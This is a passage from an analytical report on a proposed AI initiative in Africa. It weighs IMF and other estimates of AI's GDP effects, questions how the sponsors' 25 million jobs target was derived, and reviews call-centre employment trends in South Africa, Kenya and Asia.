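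The exposure figure has a similar weakness. It uses indices that other researchers published between 2021 and 2023, when AI models were far less capable. An occupation counts as exposed if its score is above the median. If better models raised every occupation's score by the same amount, the median would rise too, and the share of exposed jobs would not change. The measure is good for comparing countries, but it could miss general progress in AI.

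That progress has been fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers take. On its original chart, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that models were still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. Estimates based on the abilities of 2023 models are therefore likely to understate what AI can do in 2026, let alone in 2035.

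Evidence from real use also suggests larger gains. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses data from the AI company Anthropic and estimates that the working time AI saves across countries is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. This is already close to the gain Schindler and colleagues expect in sub-Saharan Africa after ten years of fast adoption. However, saved time may not lead to extra output, because a worker who finishes early may have nothing more useful to do.

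Other economists have used much higher numbers for richer countries. The paper cites an earlier estimate that AI would raise productivity in the United States by 6% over ten years, roughly nine times Acemoglu's result from a similar method. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year across 56 economies, which would leave productivity about 16% higher after ten years. That figure is an assumption rather than a finding, but it shows how little economists agree.

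The adoption figure may also undercount people who use the kinds of services the initiative wants to fund. It is based on data from Windows computers, with an adjustment for phones. It probably would not count a farmer who calls an AI adviser from a basic phone or a patient whose clinician checks a diagnosis with AI.

METR's results do not apply equally to all work. Training has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

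Work inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the tasks AI completes in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A small factory in Zambia would probably find it harder than leading AI companies do to turn test results into finished work.

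### Why better models may not be enough

The method multiplies exposure and saving by adoption, so progress in AI has little effect on the total while few people use it. The table below scales the IMF researchers' results to show the effect if AI affected twice as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, including in farming.

| Adoption | GDP gain with the paper's exposure and saving | GDP gain if both double |
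|---|---|---|
| Current level, about 9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Slow growth, to 16% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| High-adoption scenario | 4.0% | 16% |

If adoption stayed at its current level, AI that was four times as valuable would add less than half the gain the researchers expect from faster adoption. Even the bottom right figure is only two-thirds of the Bank's 24%. These numbers are rough, and a bigger leap in AI would change them, but they show that a powerful model does little for a region where most people cannot use it.

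Electricity, internet access and skills all limit adoption, and better AI models don't by themselves improve any of them. Andrew Tiffin, who led the IMF paper with Schindler, told Reuters that "it's hard to have anything without electricity". New power lines and undersea cables take years to build, so the region's infrastructure in 2030 will depend largely on decisions governments and investors are making now.

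Fan and Nguyen found that AI's benefits have so far reached very few people in poorer countries. Their index of how concentrated AI's value is among occupations averages 0.4 to 0.5 in rich countries, where use is spreading, but is close to 1 in developing economies, where a small group of professionals gets almost all the value. AI use also broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language. This puts much of West and Central Africa at a disadvantage and supports the case for the local-language services that the sponsors propose.

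Low wages also make AI less worth paying for. Suppose a tool costs $20 a month and cuts the time for certain tasks by 30%. If a worker earns $30 an hour, the tool saves $9 for each hour of such work and pays for itself after a little over two hours a month. If the worker earns $2 an hour, it saves 60 cents and needs about 33 hours a month to pay for itself. An employer in a low-wage country may therefore reasonably decide not to buy a tool even if it works well.

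Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that access alone may not help countries whose workers and firms lack the skills to learn from new technology and use it. They describe a threshold in education and skills, and recommend special attention to economies below it. On this view, giving every office in a country an AI model could change little if managers did not know how to reorganise work around it.

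But improvements in AI can also increase its adoption. A model that understands spoken Hausa well can serve people who cannot read, and a cheaper model can pay for itself where wages are lower. Schindler and colleagues note that freely available models such as DeepSeek's R1 have already reduced costs for African developers. Imam and Temple recommend ways of using AI that make it easier to learn and introduce, rather than policies that only widen access.

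The 0.4% therefore looks too low as a forecast for the next decade, because it leaves out improvements in AI and growth in its use. The 4% is also uncertain. The gain would be larger if the savings from AI grew as quickly as its test results improved, and smaller if electricity and skills improved slowly or farmers gained less than the researchers assume. A gain several times larger is possible, but it would require both rapid progress in AI and rapid adoption across the region.

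## What the jobs target means

The sponsors' target of 25 million jobs works out at $400 of investment per job. Job programmes in developing countries have usually cost many times that, so the target must be a forecast for whole economies, not just a count of people hired by the initiative's own projects. It probably depends on the same $1 trillion projection that looks very high compared with the IMF researchers' estimates.

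### From 40 million jobs to 25 million

In the June 2025 report, the African Development Bank listed 35–40 million "net new digital and digitally enabled jobs" and the $1 trillion among the results to expect from the same continent-wide programme in 2035 and beyond.

At the February launch, the Bank said the initiative's $10 billion alone would unlock up to 40 million new jobs by 2035, according to the text that eTrade for all copied. The Bank had taken the top of the range, which was originally credited to something much larger, and dropped the word "net". By October the figure was 25 million. UNDP's English text no longer described the jobs as new, so they could include existing jobs that the initiative improves or protects, but the French version on allAfrica still refers to creating them.

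A search up to early December 2026 found no public explanation for the reduction, though the sponsors' programme brief may contain one. The sponsors may have started subtracting jobs lost to AI, or counting only jobs with some connection to the initiative.

The phrase "digitally enabled" could make any of these totals easier to reach. If a taxi driver in Dakar starts taking bookings through an app, Senegal gains a digitally enabled job, but the same number of people are working. A count of "net new" digital jobs would include this driver unless the Bank subtracted the non-digital job that disappeared.

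### What $400 a job would mean

| Jobs figure | Investment per job if the initiative raises $10 billion | Investment needed at $8,500 per job |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | $400 | $213 billion |
| 35 million | $286 | $298 billion |
| 40 million | $250 | $340 billion |

The $8,500 comes from YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition that gave entrepreneurs grants of about $50,000 each. In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017), the economist David McKenzie compared winners with similar applicants who lost a lottery for the grants, and found that the programme cost about $8,500 for each job it created. That compares well with vocational training, which he estimated in a review of other job programmes the same year to cost roughly $17,000 to $60,000 for each extra person in work. Training costs that much per extra worker because most trainees who found jobs would have found them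 anyway.

At $8,500 a job, $10 billion would create about 1.2 million jobs, or 5% of the target. Lenders can fund more jobs by relending money that borrowers repay, but even lending the full $10 billion three times by 2035 would fund only about 3.5 million.

A real project costs far more than $400 per job. At that rate, the $20 million refrigerated warehouse planned near Dakar would have to create 50,000 jobs, or five for each of its 10,000 pallets.

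### Counting jobs and forecasting them

The low cost per job suggests that the sponsors are counting jobs well beyond their own projects. Development banks often do this, and it can be reasonable, but jobs are harder to verify the further they are from the project.

Suppose a company borrows $2 million to expand a telephone advice service for farmers. It hires 50 people directly, and an auditor could find these direct jobs on the payroll. The company also pays a call centre, a recording studio and a software firm, which together hire another 70 people. Lenders usually estimate such indirect jobs from national statistics on how much industries buy from one another.

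If the advice works, farmers may sell more maize and hire more help at harvest. An economist could forecast these jobs by estimating the gain in GDP and multiplying it by the number of jobs that usually come with each percentage point of growth. Nobody can check this forecast against a payroll, because it compares the economy with one in which the service never existed. The company could truthfully report 50 jobs, 120 jobs or several thousand, depending on which jobs it counts.

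If the 25 million is a forecast of this kind, it should be lower if the growth estimate behind it is lower. Scaling it from the Bank's 24% gain in GDP to the IMF researchers' 4% or 0.4% gives very roughly 4 million or 400,000 jobs.

The projection also implies that most of the gain would come from people who already have work. If Africa has 650 million workers in 2035, the average worker would produce about $6,500 a year without AI. At that rate, 25 million extra workers would add about $160 billion, leaving more than 80% of the $1 trillion to come from higher output per worker. This fits the sponsors' emphasis on productivity, but higher productivity does not automatically create jobs. A bakery that wastes less flour might cut its prices, sell more bread and hire another baker, or it might lay off a baker if its customers already buy all the bread they want.

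### How many jobs Africa needs

The target averages 2.5 million jobs a year over ten years. Even if the sponsors reached it, most young Africans would have to find work some other way.

| Measure of need | Number per year | Share that 2.5 million jobs would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Young Africans reaching working age, from UNDP's figure of 300 million in ten years | 30 million | 8% |
| Africans joining the workforce, according to the World Bank | 22 million | 11% |
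| New jobs needed in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Schindler and colleagues | Up to 15 million | 17% |

The measures differ partly because many people stay in school or care for relatives after they reach working age. The 22 million figure, from the World Bank's *Digital Africa* (2023), is also a few years old. The IMF paper by Schindler and colleagues covers only sub-Saharan Africa, so its 17% makes the target, which includes North Africa, look larger than it should.

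Covering a tenth of the need would still be a large achievement for one initiative. UNDP estimates that 1.2 billion young people in developing economies will enter the workforce over the next decade, but that those economies will create only 400 million jobs. At the same ratio, 200 million of Africa's 300 million young people would lack a job, and 25 million more jobs would close an eighth of that gap. The day after the October release, UNDP also started a separate Jobs for Prosperity Facility to identify industries that could employ more people and match training to what employers want. If both programmes worked in the same country, they could easily count the same jobs.

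A count of jobs also misses low earnings, which are much of the problem. Few Africans can afford to be unemployed, so those without a formal job usually farm, trade or do odd jobs for very little money. Schindler and colleagues argue that the region needs more productive jobs as well as more of them. A credit tool that doubled a trader's income would meet the need for more productive work without adding to the sponsors' job total.

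### Jobs at risk and jobs that AI could assist

Schindler and colleagues divided the occupations exposed to AI by whether a person would still have to oversee the AI for social, ethical or physical reasons. Doctors and data-entry clerks are both exposed, for example, but doctors are harder to replace because patients expect a person to take responsibility for their care.

| Type of job | Sub-Saharan Africa | Europe and the Americas |
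|---|---|---|
| Little exposed to AI | 77% | 44–45% |
| At risk of replacement | 13% | 30–32% |
| Likely to benefit from AI's help | 10% | About 25% |

Most jobs in sub-Saharan Africa have little exposure to AI because they involve farm work, informal services and other manual tasks. Botswana, Mauritius, Namibia, Nigeria, the Seychelles and South Africa have a mix of jobs closer to that of middle-income countries elsewhere, so they could both lose and gain more from AI.

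If the region has about 430 million workers, about 55 million are in jobs at risk and 42 million are in jobs that AI could assist. AI would have to replace a little under half of the jobs at risk to cancel out 25 million new ones. That is unlikely to happen quickly where few employers use AI and low wages make people cheaper than software. But the exposure scores predate current models, which can do much more office work.

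The sponsors need to say whether the 25 million is a net figure. AI can take over people's tasks and also create new ones for them, and total employment depends on which happens faster. Suppose a bank uses AI credit scoring to lend to more traders. It hires 300 field agents and dismisses 200 loan clerks, a net gain of 100 jobs. If a rival without the software loses customers and dismisses 80 people, the country's net gain is only 20. A lender that financed the bank and counted only its new hires would report 300.

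The best evidence for the sponsors' optimism is research, cited by Schindler and colleagues, which found that undersea internet cables raised employment by 4% to 10% in the African areas they connected. If Africa has about 500 million workers today, a 5% rise would be 25 million jobs, so the target is not absurd for a technology that reaches nearly everyone. However, the cables mainly helped people find customers and information, whereas AI can also do some of their work.

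### Outsourced customer service as a test

Call centres are one of the first places to look for job losses, because chatbots can already answer many routine questions. Call centres also matter to African governments as a source of office work for young people. *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector* (Militzer, 2026) describes AI as a challenge to earlier ideas about creating such jobs.

The industry has started to shrink worldwide. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009. All eight were in the past two years, and the latest fall was the steepest.

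The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, which does not prove that chatbots caused it. But Revelio Labs also found that call-centre employment in middle-income countries moved in line with other office work until ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Since then, call-centre employment has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing, a difference that a general slowdown would not explain.

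Workers who leave call centres in these countries rarely move up. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. A programme could therefore create as many jobs as AI destroys and still leave many affected workers worse off.

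South Africa's outsourcing industry sped up its hiring in 2025 while the worldwide industry was shrinking. It created 26,346 jobs serving foreign customers that year, its best since 2018, according to *Business services job opportunities on the rise* by BPESA, the industry's own association. About 90% of the jobs went to young people. The 2024 total was 20,518 (Creamer Media, 2025), so hiring rose by 28%. Total employment in South African outsourcing had already grown from 65,000 in 2019 to an estimated 150,000 in 2024, according to ITWeb.

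These results are good but small compared with the initiative's target. Africa would need about 95 industries adding jobs at this rate to reach 2.5 million a year. BPESA aims for 350,000 to 500,000 cumulative new jobs by 2030, at most 2% of the 25 million.

South Africa's outsourcing industry added jobs, but the country's formal employment outside farming fell by 102,000 over the same year, according to Stats SA's *SA’s Formal Non-Agricultural Employment Rises in Fourth Quarter of 2025*. One industry's gains are therefore a poor guide to employment across the economy. The figures contain no evidence that AI caused the losses.

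In April 2026 the outsourcing company Sama announced plans to lay off 1,108 workers in Nairobi, Kenya (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Sama blamed the loss of a contract with Meta and did not cite AI as a cause. Losing a single foreign client can end more than a thousand jobs at once, whether or not AI replaces the workers. A search found no comparable recent figures for Egypt or Ghana.

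Evidence from Asia supports the optimists. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, although entry-level openings are a concern, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The economist Torsten Slok argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, unemployment would be rising in the Philippines and India. Fortune reported that from 2021 to July 2026 it fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India. These unemployment figures are weak evidence about call centres, because 2021 was a pandemic year and a recovery in shops and hotels could hide job losses elsewhere.

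Call-centre jobs can grow in a few countries while declining worldwide if companies are moving work to places with lower wages. Suppose Africa has 100 of the world's 1,000 call-centre agents. If AI reduces the total to 900 but Africa's share rises from 10% to 15%, it will have 135. The French company TP seems to be both cutting jobs with AI and moving work to Africa. Revelio Labs reported that TP wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, while ITWeb reported that TP had opened a call centre in Cape Town and promised further investment. Africa can keep gaining jobs this way for some years, but only until most of the work that can move has moved.

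The kind of work South Africa is gaining adds to the risk. Voice calls made up 71% of the new positions in 2025, according to Von Maltitz (2026) in *AI could reduce call centre job churn*. He runs a company that sells AI voice agents, and argues that they will take over the most tedious calls and that staff will stay longer as a result. Whitehead (2026), in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, reports that the problems left for people are harder and take longer to solve. That could protect experienced staff, but it leaves fewer simple calls for beginners to learn on.

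Job losses could also be hard to see. Von Maltitz cites estimates that 45% to 60% of staff in offshore voice centres leave each year. If half the agents in a centre of 1,000 leave in a year, its owner can shrink it to 500 without dismissing anyone. These losses would not appear in redundancy figures, and the people affected would be school leavers who might otherwise have been hired.
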